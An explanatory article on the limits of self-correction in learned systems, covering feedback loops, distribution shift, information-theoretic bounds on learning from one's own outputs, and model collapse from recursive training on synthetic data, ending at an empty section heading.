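# Why self-correction is hard for learned systems: feedback loops, distribution shift and learning from one's own outputs

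## What does it take for a learned system to correct itself?

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from examples rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Spam filters, credit-scoring systems, speech recognisers and chatbots are all learned systems. Each is built around a model, which is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A large chatbot has billions of them. Learned systems make mistakes, and their builders would like them to find and correct those mistakes with little outside help, either through further training or during a task. This is hard because a system needs some information that an error has not affected in order to remove that error reliably. The difficulty therefore depends more on where the model's information comes from than on how capable the model is.

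### Training against an outside answer

Training a model means adjusting its parameters until its outputs fit a body of data. The loss is a number that measures how poorly they fit. Suppose a model estimates the price of a house at 300 thousand pounds, and the house sold for 340 thousand. One common loss is the squared difference, here (300 − 340)² = 1,600. The training algorithm calculates which direction to move each parameter to lower the loss, then moves each one slightly in that direction. If every update closes half the gap, the estimate goes from 300 to 320, 330 and 335, and the loss falls to 400, 100 and 25. Real training uses many houses at once and lowers the average loss, so one estimate may get worse while most improve.

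Language models learn in much the same way. The data are text, the task is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred.

This is supervised learning, and the correct answer attached to each example is the label. It corrects errors because the label doesn't depend on the model's estimate. The house sold for 340 whatever the model estimated, so a bad estimate produces a large loss, which produces a large correction. If the model's own estimate replaced the label, the loss would be (300 − 300)² = 0 and no parameter would change, even though the estimate would still be 40 too low.

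A learned system can correct itself using imperfect labels, but it needs an independent signal, meaning information about correctness whose errors the system did not itself produce. Suppose a model learns to estimate prices from sales that clerks record. If the clerks mistype prices at random, the mistakes largely cancel over thousands of sales. If every clerk leaves out the same tax, the model learns to leave it out too. In neither case does the clerks' mistake depend on the model's estimate.

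### When the data change

Training lowers a model's average loss on the training distribution, the mix of inputs and labels that the training data came from, but it guarantees little about performance elsewhere. A distribution shift is a difference between that mix and the one the model is later used on. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a model trained before 2023 that still places the footballer Lionel Messi at Paris Saint-Germain instead of Inter Miami. This is a concept shift, because the right answer to the same question has changed. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and answer stays the same. In a label shift, some answers become more or less common, but the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before.

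The cause of a distribution shift matters for self-correction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) uses hospital examples to distinguish exogenous shift, which comes from the world, from endogenous shift, which comes from the model's own deployment. An ageing population changes the patients whether or not the hospital uses any software, while a triage model that alters when and how patients arrive changes its own inputs. A model that predicts readmission can also change how symptoms relate to outcomes. Staff give extra care to the patients it flags, some of those patients stay well, and their symptoms no longer predict readmission as they did before.

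Most real shift is a mixture, and Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write it as one:

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t)·D(θ) + α_t·P_t

θ denotes the model's parameters, D(θ) the data that the world produces in response to that model, P_t the data that would have come anyway at time t, and α_t the weight on P_t. At α_t = 1, the model has no influence on the data, and its builders can keep up by retraining on recent data, provided the data does not change too fast. At α_t = 0, every retraining changes the model, which in turn changes the data it was trained to fit.

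### Two thermostats

Control engineers have long dealt with systems whose outputs come back as inputs. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary for a control textbook, calls a set of systems closed loop when they are connected in a cycle and open loop when the cycle is broken. A heater on a timer is open loop because it runs for an hour every morning, whatever the temperature of the room. A thermostat closes the loop by measuring the room's temperature, comparing it with the temperature the owner has set, and switching the heater on or off according to the difference.

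A closed loop can correct an error, but whether it does depends on the sensor. Save on Energy's *The best thermostat placement for energy efficiency* advises householders not to mount a thermostat above an air vent, because the vent can cause false readings. Suppose the owner sets 20 degrees, the vent blows air at 40, and a fifth of the air at the sensor comes straight from the vent. When the room reaches 15 degrees, the sensor reads 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 40 = 20, and the heater cuts out. The room stays at about 15, although the display shows 20 each time the heater stops.

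Both thermostats influence their own readings, since a heater warms the room that the sensor measures. In the good installation, the heat reaches the sensor only through the room. In the bad one, some heat also reaches the sensor directly, so the reading gets closer to the target without the room doing so. The faulty loop is also stable, which shows that a system can settle into a steady state that is wrong.

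In machine learning, a closed loop is any process in which a system's outputs influence the inputs, data or rewards it later receives. Conventional training is open loop by this definition, and *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes it that way, because the loss compares each output with a fixed reference and the data does not change in response to what the model produced. The survey considers this a weakness because a model that never encounters the consequences of an early mistake gets no practice in recovering from one. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) adds that regular retraining does not close a loop by itself. If the new examples would have arrived regardless of the model's decisions, the system has memory but is still open loop.

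### What happens to an error that comes back

A single line of algebra covers much of what can happen in a closed loop. Let e(t) be the error after round t. Then

e(t+1) = a·e(t) + ε(t)

where a is the share of the error that survives the trip round the loop and ε(t) is whatever new error enters on the way. A recursion of this form appears in the proofs of Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, a study of models that their operators retrain on data the models have influenced.

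When a model is retrained on a mix of true labels and its own estimates, a is the share of labels it made itself. Suppose half of the house-price model's new training labels are true sale prices and half are its own old estimates. For the house that sold at 340 and that the model puts at 300, the average label is 320, so a model that fits the new data perfectly is off by 20 instead of 40, and a = 0.5. If all the labels are the model's own, a = 1. Mixing labels cannot push a above 1 unless the loop also amplifies errors. Hardt's example of a video platform shows how this might happen, since the platform gives more prominence to videos with a high predicted watch time. If a prediction is ten minutes too high and the better placement makes people watch the video for eleven extra minutes, a = 1.1.

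The table below shows the results for the three values, starting from an error of 10. The last column leaves out that starting error and shows the typical size of the error built up by fresh noise alone, assuming the noise in each round is independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.

| a | after 1 round | after 5 | after 10 | after 20 | noise alone, after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
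| 0.5 | 5 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4.5 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 16.1 | 25.9 | 67.3 | 14.5 |

At a = 0.5, the starting error dies out and the noise stays small, because each round halves what remains from earlier rounds. At a = 1, the starting error stays. Hardt points out that a model trained only on its own output does not change at all, assuming unlimited data. With limited data, each round adds a little sampling noise that nothing removes, and the typical size of the accumulated noise grows with the square root of the number of rounds. This drift contributes to model collapse, the degradation of models over generations of training on model-made data. At a = 1.1, the error grows by a tenth each round, and so does all the noise added in earlier rounds.

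A small a does not correct a biased outside signal. If ε averages 1 instead of 0, the error settles at 1/(1 − a), which is 2 when a = 0.5 and 10 when a = 0.9. The loop is stable in both cases, but it enlarges the bias.

The factor a can also be negative. Drivers who follow a traffic forecast jam the road it recommended, so an estimate that was too low for that road one day may be too high the next. The error then changes sign every round, shrinking if a is −0.5 and growing if a is −1.1. Pagan and colleagues therefore warn against equating positive feedback with instability and negative feedback with safety. They also note that the simple rule for positive feedback holds only in linear systems. On a real platform, the growth at a = 1.1 eventually stops because people have only so many hours to watch videos. Hardt also lets a vary across inputs and rounds, so a model's errors may shrink on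 common cases while growing on rare ones.

### Four ways back to the model

Outputs return to a model through its training data, its reward, the world it acts on, or the context of the task in hand.

The training-data route is the slowest, often taking months. A chatbot writes articles, people post them on the web, and a company collects them to train the next chatbot. Data that a model produced are called synthetic, and newly collected data from outside the loop are called fresh.

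Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward. When the model assigns that reward itself, its judgments feed back into its training, so a chatbot that grades its own essays learns to write more like the ones it graded well. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026) sets out a range of feedback that a language model might get on an answer, from none, through the result of running its code and the assessment of a judge model, to a verdict of right or wrong from a checking program. The judge may be the same model that wrote the answer, in which case it is likely to miss the same kinds of error that it makes when writing. Running the code avoids this problem for errors that cause a crash, because the code will crash however the model rates it.

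When people act on a prediction, they can change the outcome and create a feedback loop. In an example from Fybish and Susnjak, a bank's model rates an applicant as risky, the bank charges a higher interest rate, and the extra cost causes the default the model predicted. Researchers call this performative prediction. The bank's records then show a correct forecast, but not whether the applicant would have repaid a cheaper loan.

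The context route takes seconds and changes no parameters. A language model produces one token at a time, and each token is added to the text from which the model produces the next, as *Thinking Machines* (2025) describes. If a model mistakenly writes 12 × 8 = 98 in the second line of a calculation, it produces the third line from text that includes the error. The model also causes a small distribution shift this way, because the preceding text in its original training came from existing documents rather than its own output.

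One system can have several of these loops at once. Pagan and colleagues show this for lending, where a single decision can change the applicant's finances, credit score and repayment, the lender's future training data, and who applies next.

### Detecting, locating, changing

Self-correction involves three tasks, which Li (2026) defines in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* for a model that has solved a mathematical problem in steps. Detection is judging whether the solution is right, localisation is identifying the first wrong step, and correction is producing a new solution with the right answer. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) combines the same tasks in a procedure where the model checks its reasoning, finds the first faulty step, goes back to the last sound one and generates new reasoning from there.

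In each step of supervised training, the loss measures how far an output is from its label, the gradient measures how much each parameter contributed to the error, and the update changes the parameters to reduce it. All three depend on the label. A deployed model usually has no label, so it needs another source of information to detect an error, trace its cause and correct it.

Each of these jobs can also fail while the others succeed. Suppose the calculation above goes on to add 4, giving 98 + 4 = 102, when the correct result is 100. A model that rereads this and approves it has failed to detect the error. A model that doubts the result but rechecks only the addition, finds it correct and stops has failed to locate the error. A model that correctly returns to the multiplication but writes 94 instead of 96 has failed to repair it. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) argues that locating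 errors is the binding constraint for language models, because they can repair a mistake once they know where it is but cannot reliably find it. Experiments are needed to determine how far that holds.

Deployed systems also fail where they lack feedback on their errors. Pagan and colleagues describe speech recognisers that work badly for non-native speakers, who then stop using them. The makers could probably fix the fault if they knew about it, but they no longer receive the recordings that would reveal it.

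Detection can also fail by raising a false alarm, flagging a right answer as wrong. In intrinsic self-correction, a model detects, locates and repairs its errors with no outside information about whether its answer is right, and false alarms can lose more right answers than the repairs gain. In an invented example, a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right. It flags half of the 100 wrong answers, locates the fault in 25 of those, and repairs 20. It also flags 6 percent of the right answers, 54 in all, and spoils 27 of them in revision. It ends with 893 right answers, seven fewer than it started with. A more accurate model has fewer errors to repair and more right answers to spoil.

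## Can a model learn anything new from its own outputs?

Suppose a company trains a language model only on text that an earlier copy of the model wrote, with no fresh data, no human selection and no check that the text is correct. If the new model imitates the old one perfectly, nothing changes. The new model also cannot hold more information about the outside world than the old one did. These limits don't rule out the model becoming more reliable or working out consequences of what it already holds.

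### Perfect imitation changes nothing

Let Q(x) be the probability that the old model produces output x, and P(x) the probability that its successor gives to the same output. The successor's loss on x is −log P(x). Its average over the old model's outputs is the cross-entropy, which splits into two parts:

−Σ Q(x) log P(x) = −Σ Q(x) log Q(x) + Σ Q(x) log[Q(x)/P(x)] = H(Q) + KL(Q‖P)

The entropy H(Q) measures how varied the old model's outputs are and does not depend on the successor. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how far P is from Q. Since log y is never more than y − 1, −KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q log(P/Q) ≤ Σ Q(P/Q − 1) = 1 − 1 = 0. The divergence is therefore never negative and is zero only when P = Q, so the successor with the lowest loss is an exact copy of the old model.

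Suppose the old model, asked for 12 × 8, answers 96 with probability 0.7 and 98 with probability 0.3. On training data sampled from these answers, an exact copy has an average loss of 0.61. A better successor, which answers 96 with probability 0.9, has a loss of 0.76, because it gives the 98s in the data a probability of only 0.1. Training on this data would push its probability of answering 96 back down to 0.7.

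*On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* (Zenil, 2026) calls pure self-imitation "an identity operation" for this reason. If a successor model improves, something other than imitation must have determined the direction of the change.

The result assumes unlimited samples, a successor that can represent Q, training that reaches the minimum, and unfiltered outputs. With limited samples, the successor drifts at random and loses information. If a filter gives each output x a weight w(x), the best successor matches w(x)Q(x), rescaled to sum to one, instead of Q. For example, a filter that removes two thirds of the 98s leaves 0.7 for 96 and 0.1 for 98, so the successor answers 96 seven times in eight. Most self-improvement methods rely on some filter of this kind.

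### No new facts about the world

The second argument uses mutual information, I(X; Z), which is the number of bits by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about X. Let X be a fact about the world, such as the score of a football match, and let Z_t be the model at round t. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, write the loop as a chain:

X → Z_t → synthetic data → Z_{t+1}

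Each stage depends on the earlier ones only through the stage just before it. The information that both models together carry about X can be added up in either order:

I(X; Z_t) + I(X; Z_{t+1} | Z_t) = I(X; Z_{t+1}) + I(X; Z_t | Z_{t+1})

The vertical bar means "given". Once Z_t is known, Z_{t+1} adds nothing about X, because it came from Z_t and from random numbers unrelated to the match. The second term on the left is therefore zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so

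I(X; Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X; Z_t)

The data-processing inequality implies that if a model has no information about the score of a match, a successor trained only on its reports of that match will have no information about the score either, however many reports there are.

The inequality holds only if nothing else related to X enters the loop, and in practice a lot does. Engineers may run the model's code against tests, or keep whichever of five training runs did best on an exam with human-written answers. If S is such a signal, the upper limit rises to I(X; Z_t) + I(X; S | Z_t), so S helps only if it carries information about X that the model lacks. The signal must also stay independent. Li and colleagues repeatedly retrained a judge model on its own verdicts, without outside criteria, and it accepted fewer answers each round although the answers had not changed.

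Li and colleagues conclude that synthetic data improve a model only when an outside signal enters the loop. The inequality does not support a claim that strong, because a model can become more accurate without gaining information. A model that gets every yes-or-no question wrong carries as much information about the answers as one that gets them all right, since anyone could reverse its replies. Likewise, a model that answers 96 seven times in ten could start answering 96 every time without learning anything new about multiplication.

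### Working out what the data imply

Mutual information also does not account for the computation needed to extract information. In an example from Zenil, a list of positions contains a single 1, and a learner must find where it is. With eight positions, the full list holds 3 bits of information about the location. A learner that can inspect only four positions obtains 2 bits on average, while one that inspects all eight obtains 3 bits from the same list.

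*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) makes an optimistic argument from this gap. Mathematicians derive new results from axioms without any new observations, and AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned sophisticated strategies by playing against itself. The paper defines epiplexity as the amount of structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Random noise is hard to predict but has no structure to extract, and a string of identical symbols has very little.

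A model can learn from its own outputs when it is easier to set a problem than to solve it. For example, multiplying 89 by 97 to get 8,633 is easier than finding the factors of 8,633. A model that multiplies reliably can therefore write factoring exercises with correct answers and train on them. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) accept that this creates no new information in the ordinary sense, but argue that it can turn what looked like noise to the model into structure it can learn. The exercises must be neither too easy nor too hard for the model. Liu and colleagues cite a system whose problem-setter drifted towards tasks such as f(x) = x, where the answer is the input. They argue that lasting improvement also needs outside material and a model whose capacity grows.

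Self-play in a board game is the clearest example of a model learning from data it made itself. The program plays both sides and generates every game it trains on, but separate code applies the rules and determines the winner. The result is an independent signal because it does not depend on how highly the program rated its position. The rules also determine the best move in every position, so a player who knows the rules lacks only computation, which self-play provides. If the program instead awarded itself a win whenever it rated its own position highly, it would learn to reach positions that it overrates.

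Zenil tested how much computation helps when the evidence is fixed, using 48 hidden rules that each generated a string of 0s and 1s. The predictors saw 16 symbols and had to continue the string. Predictions improved as the search admitted longer candidate rules, even with no new data. At the largest setting, averaging over all the rules that fitted the evidence gave 74.8 percent accuracy on the next 64 symbols, compared with 54.4 percent for a small neural network trained on the same 16. However, the search covered the same four families of rules that had produced the strings, which gave it a strong hint about the answer.

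### Making a model's best answers its usual ones

A language model's answers are partly random, so it may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Sharpening is training that makes a model more likely to give the answers it already scores highly. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) uses sharpening to explain how a model can improve without outside feedback and without violating the data-processing inequality.

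In the simplest version, the model's score for an answer is the probability it gives to the whole text. This is easy to calculate for one answer, but finding the highest-scoring answer can take an impractical amount of searching. The answer a model usually produces may therefore not be the one it scores highest. To improve the model, we can sample many answers to each question, keep the highest-scoring one, and train on the answers kept. Huang and colleagues tested the selection step on seven models and six tasks, with 50 samples per question. It often beat the standard method of taking the most probable token at each step. Training on the selected answers also raised accuracy in the cases they tried, so the model could get the benefit without sampling 50 answers each time.

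This works only if the right answer appears among the samples. If each attempt has probability p of producing it, the chance of seeing it at least once in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With 50 attempts, that chance is 64 percent when p is 2 percent, but only 0.5 percent when p is 0.01 percent. Huang and colleagues prove that training on filtered samples depends on this coverage, although a reinforcement-learning version that explores unlikely answers can in theory avoid this dependence.

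For sharpening to help, the model must also favour the correct answer. If the correct answer is 96 and the model gives it seven times in ten, sharpening makes the model always right. But if the model gives 98 seven times in ten, sharpening makes it always wrong, which is a central danger when a model rewards itself.

### Checking answers and producing them

How much a model can gain from filtering its own answers depends on how well it can tell the good ones from the bad. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this with the generation-verification gap:

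gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

Here f is the model that generates answers, g is the model that checks them, and J is average accuracy. The checker gives each answer a score û_g, the function w turns scores into weights, and f[w(û_g)] is the reweighted set of answers. In self-improvement, f and g are the same model. Suppose it gives 400 right and 600 wrong answers to a question, then checks them and keeps 300 right and 300 wrong. Accuracy rises from 40 to 50 percent, so the gap is 10 points. The relative gap divides this by the room for improvement, here 60 points, which gives about 17 percent.

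Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from models that are now several generations old. On school mathematics, the smallest models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. When models reasoned before giving a score, the relative gap grew with the computation used in pre-training. Results for Qwen-2, a family of open models, on trivia questions and 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles show how much the task matters. The trivia gaps are for the better of two filtering rules.

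| Parameters | Trivia accuracy (%) | Trivia gap (points) | Sudoku accuracy (%) | Sudoku gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.87 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| 7 billion | 29.09 | 0.79 | 2.09 | −0.07 |
| 72 billion | 41.45 | 0.28 | 8.82 | 16.99 |

Checking a finished Sudoku is much easier than solving one, but Song and colleagues found that only the largest model they tested could use this to improve, roughly tripling its accuracy. Even that model gained almost nothing on trivia. The researchers suggest that a model that never learned a fact can neither produce nor recognise it.

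A later paper, *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026), complicates that explanation. Davidson and colleagues taught invented facts to eight open models and tested them throughout training. The models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it, and recognition lasted better than production when training moved on to unrelated facts. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar pattern on stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. There is therefore a gap between recognising and producing facts, but it may not help a model teach itself. Davidson and colleagues mostly supplied the candidate answers, whereas a model teaching itself has to generate its own. If it almost never produces the right answer, it will rarely have a correct one to select.

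They also found that after they replaced a fact with a new version, the models produced the new answer but still accepted the old one when checking answers. A filter built on those checks would let outdated answers through.

### When the rounds stop helping

Repeating the process brings diminishing returns. In experiments by Song and colleagues, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, regardless of model size. The models became more accurate on a single attempt but less likely to produce at least one correct answer over many attempts, because rare correct answers had disappeared along with the wrong ones.

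Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, propose a way to detect this point. After each round they fit a small language model to the questions and answers of that round. They then measure how much worse it predicts the next round's text than the text it was fitted to. They call the difference the learnable information gain, C_t. If the small model fits perfectly, its average loss on the new data D_t is H(D_t) + KL(D_t‖D_{t−1}), by the cross-entropy identity above, and its loss on the old data is H(D_{t−1}). Subtracting gives

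C_t = KL(D_t‖D_{t−1}) + H(D_t) − H(D_{t−1})

They tested this on a loop in which a model writes mathematics questions, samples several answers to each, and treats the most common answer as correct. The gain reached zero in round 3. Accuracy peaked at 42.99 percent in round 4 and had fallen to 28.93 percent by round 15, and the average number of distinct correct solutions per problem nearly halved. In all six methods they examined, accuracy rose, levelled off and declined, and the gain fell below a warning threshold one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping the loop when the gain stayed below that threshold for two rounds raised average accuracy across the methods from 39.01 to 46.32 percent.

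The measure detects novelty, so a high gain does not show that the model is learning anything correct. A round full of new mistakes would also be hard to predict and could score well. A gain near zero is a more useful warning that the loop is running out of material. In a separate comparison, adding selected outside examples after the loop stopped raised the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 53.55 to 55.67 percent.

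### How far a model can go alone

A self-training system can avoid collapse even if the share of outside information in its training falls towards zero. The first version of Zenil's paper, in January 2026, argued that collapse was inevitable in that case, but the current version withdraws the claim. If a fraction α_t of each update comes from the true distribution, the share of the original error left after t rounds is (1 − α_0)(1 − α_1)…(1 − α_{t−1}), so the outcome depends on the cumulative amount of correction. With fractions of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error shrinks towards zero even though the outside share does too. If the fractions fall faster, as in 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never drops below half its original size.

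Zenil now emphasizes whether anything independent judges the results. In another experiment with the hidden rules, three systems began with eight true symbols and added evidence for 14 rounds. One that accepted its own predictions as evidence ended with 53.8 percent accuracy on later symbols. One that received true symbols at random positions reached 99.0 percent, and one that requested the most uncertain symbols reached 100 percent. All three agreed perfectly with the evidence they had accepted, so the failing system had no internal sign that anything was wrong.

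On the pessimistic reading, this is a serious obstacle to open-ended self-improvement. Fixed rules can determine who wins a chess game, but a system that keeps gaining abilities would also have to improve its own standards of judgment, and those could drift. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, lends this some support. It reports that self-improvement is strongest where the evaluator is most reliable, as with formal proof checkers, and weakest where models rely on their own assessment. The studies behind this pattern differ widely, so it is not a controlled comparison.

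Optimists accept the same mathematics but emphasise how much models could still work out from what they already have. A short list of axioms has more consequences than anyone could ever derive, and a program can check many of them without human help. The disagreement is largely about how much useful knowledge can be derived this way. Most knowledge of mathematics and board games can be, but a model cannot derive the score of last night's match. In empirical science, a model can work out what a theory predicts but needs a measurement to find out whether the prediction is true.

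## What happens when each model is trained on the output of the last?

A model can imitate its predecessor without losing anything only if it has unlimited samples, because any finite sample leaves out some of what the predecessor could produce. Suppose a company trains one model on real data, a second only on the first one's output, a third only on the second's, and so on. Each round is a generation. Researchers call this the replace regime because each generation's data replace the earlier data, whereas the accumulate regime keeps the earlier data.

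The replace regime usually leads to model collapse, a term that papers define in several ways. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), the *Nature* paper that made the problem widely known, distinguishes two stages. In early collapse, models lose information about the tails, or rare cases, of the original distribution. In late collapse, their output barely resembles the original data and often varies much less.

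### How rare items disappear

The simplest language model is a table of word frequencies. It counts how often each word occurs in M training examples and then produces words at those rates. If a word has probability q, each example is a different word with probability 1 − q, so the word is missing from all M examples with probability (1 − q)^M. For a word with probability one in a thousand and 1,000 examples, this is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. If the word is missing, the next table gives it a probability of zero, so it never appears in the training examples of later generations.

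A word that survives the first round faces the same risk in the next. The table below gives the approximate chance that a word has vanished when each generation trains on 1,000 examples.

| Original probability | Expected copies in 1,000 | Lost after 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 0.004% | 4% | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 97% | 98% |

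The average frequency of the one-in-a-thousand word over many repetitions of the whole process does not change. After ten generations, the word is gone in 84 percent of repetitions and, on average, about six times as common as it should be in the rest.

Biologists call the same process genetic drift. In a small population, chance alone decides which gene variants the next generation inherits, and a variant that nobody inherits is gone unless a mutation recreates it. A common measure of diversity, H, is the probability that two random draws differ. Two draws from the new table trace back to the same training example with probability 1/M, in which case they must match. Otherwise, they are two separate draws from the old table and differ with probability H. So the expected diversity is

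H(t+1) = (1 − 1/M)·H(t)

If each model trains on 1,000 examples, diversity takes about 693 generations to halve, but most words that occur once in a thousand disappear within five. Summary measures of diversity can therefore stay high long after the rare cases have gone.

Shumailov and colleagues show that this process always ends with a single item. Random sampling eventually produces a training set in which every example is the same, and every later set is then identical. The probability that a given item is the one left equals its original frequency. Unlike a frequency table, a neural network can give some probability to a sentence missing from its training data. It may therefore bring back a rare sentence, but it can also produce sentences that were never in the real data.

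### Why typical variance shrinks when average variance does not

A bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, shows more clearly how averages can hide collapse. The model now has two parameters, a mean and a variance. Each generation draws n = 100 numbers from the previous bell curve, calculates their mean x̄, and estimates the variance with the standard formula

s² = Σ(x_i − x̄)² / (n − 1)

Dividing by n − 1 makes the variance estimate unbiased, meaning it is right on average, so the expected variance stays at its original value after any number of generations. In a typical run, however, the variance falls to about 36 percent of that value after 100 generations.

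The reason is that the errors multiply. With 100 samples, an estimate of the variance is typically off by about 14 percent. A generation that is 14 percent too high followed by one that is 14 percent too low gives 1.14 × 0.86 = 0.98, a loss of 2 percent over two generations. Fifty such pairs leave about 36 percent of the original variance. More exactly, with n samples, the logarithm of the variance changes by about −1/(n − 1) per generation on average. For n = 100, this adds up to −1.01 after 100 generations, and e^−1.01 = 0.36. The average stays at 1 because the variance grows very large in a few runs.

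In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, Xu, He and Cheng (2025) simulated a slightly simpler version, in which the mean is known, 10,000 times with 100 samples per generation. The variance had dropped below 0.05 in about 10 percent of runs after 100 generations and in over 70 percent after 500. The largest variance after 500 generations exceeded 10,000. Xu and colleagues argue that the typical run is a better guide than the average across runs, because a developer trains only one sequence of language models.

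The mean, by contrast, drifts, because each generation's estimate lands slightly to one side of the last and nothing pulls it back. If the variance stays at 1, the variance of the estimated mean after T generations is T/n, so after 100 generations with 100 samples the mean has typically drifted a full standard deviation from the truth. This is the loop with a = 1, where noise keeps accumulating. When the variance shrinks as well, the steps get smaller and the mean settles wherever it has reached. The final model then produces nearly identical outputs centered on the wrong value.

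Shumailov and colleagues prove that in this setting the variance goes to zero with probability 1, while the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Rare runs again dominate that average. In a typical run, the bell curve shrinks to a point at a finite distance from the true mean.

How fast this happens depends on the sample size, n. The typical variance takes roughly n generations to fall to 37 percent of its starting value, or about a million generations with a million samples. Sampling noise alone therefore changes the broad shape of a large model's output very slowly. It can eliminate rare items much sooner, because their survival depends on how many copies the sample contains.

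### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues identify three errors. They consider the first, statistical approximation error, the primary one. It is sampling noise, and it disappears as the sample grows.

Functional expressivity error occurs when a model cannot represent the data's distribution, no matter how much data it is trained on. For example, a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks puts much of its probability in the gap between them. If this were the only source of error, it would occur only once, because the next model can represent a single bell curve exactly.

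Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure, for example from the choice of loss or the kinds of solution the algorithm tends to find. It could remain even with unlimited data and a model able to represent anything.

These errors interact. A more flexible model can fit the true distribution better, but it can also fit the noise in its sample more closely and pass that noise on.

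### Nine generations of a small language model

To test whether language models collapse in this way, Shumailov and colleagues took OPT-125m, a trained model from Meta with 125 million parameters, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They then cut the text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64, which gave an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next generation on that dataset, and so on for nine generations. They ran each experiment five times with different random seeds.

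They measured performance on real wikitext2 text by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 34 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125m scored 115 before fine-tuning on the real text and 34 after.

In one setting, each generation trained for five epochs, or passes through the data, and the researchers kept none of the original text for training. They report a loss of performance "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which probably means that perplexity rose by that amount, since it started at 34 and their chart runs from 35 to 60. Even the degraded models were much better on this text than OPT-125m had been before fine-tuning. In the other setting, each generation trained for ten epochs, and every round included a random 10 percent of the original data points. Performance deteriorated only slightly, on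 a chart that runs from 32 to 42.

The researchers also used the first fine-tuned model to score the text that later generations wrote. A growing share of that text was highly probable according to the first model, as one would expect if rare material was disappearing. But there was also a growing share that the first model would almost never have written. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with somewhat confused sentences on architecture. The fifth generation produced a long list of languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of various colours. To test whether repetition was causing the decline, the researchers penalised repeated phrases, but perplexity doubled compared with the original.

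The experiment shows that indiscriminate reuse of generated text can damage a small model within a few generations. It leaves several things untested:

- **Training from scratch.** Every generation started from a model that had already learned from a large body of human text. The researchers expected similar results from larger models trained from scratch but did not run that experiment, citing its cost in carbon emissions.
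- **Ordinary sampling.** The models wrote with five-way beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step. The theory above assumes random draws from the model, while beam search deliberately favours probable text. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of finite samples from the effect of the search.
- **The value of the retained data alone.** The setting with 10 percent real data also had twice as many epochs, so two things changed at once.

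Shumailov and colleagues also note that their proofs mostly concern an unlimited number of generations, and that complete collapse may or may not occur within a few.

### Faces, digits and the preference for good-looking output

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained StyleGAN2, an image generator, on photographs of faces and a diffusion model on handwritten digits. They trained each generation from scratch, and from the second generation on, they used only synthetic images as training data. They coined the term Model Autophagy Disorder by analogy with mad cow disease, which spread when cattle ate feed made from other cattle.

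Precision measures the share of generated images that look real, and recall measures how much of the real images' variety the generator covers. With unbiased sampling, both fell over the generations. Faint cross-hatched marks on the generated faces, probably a trace of the network's architecture, grew stronger each round. By the tenth generation, the digits were illegible.

People who use image generators, however, usually pick the best pictures or use settings that favour typical, high-quality images. Alemohammad and colleagues represent this bias with a number λ, where 1 means unbiased sampling and lower values mean stronger selection. At λ = 0.7 for faces and 0.5 for digits, precision rose instead of falling, but recall dropped even faster than with unbiased sampling. The digits stayed readable but converged on a single version of each numeral.

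For the bell curve, sampling with bias λ multiplies the variance by λ every generation, on top of any sampling noise. At λ = 0.9, about 35 percent of the variance is left after ten generations. Sampling noise alone, with n = 100, takes a hundred generations to cause the same loss. Collecting more samples does not prevent the loss from bias, because the bias is the same in a large sample.

Language models have similar settings. A low temperature shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, and top-p and top-k sampling exclude unlikely ones. The survey *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes how these settings remove rare events from generated text, which then becomes the next training set. The settings make output look better to each user, so a developer who judges single answers would see no reason to change them.

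### When more data stops helping

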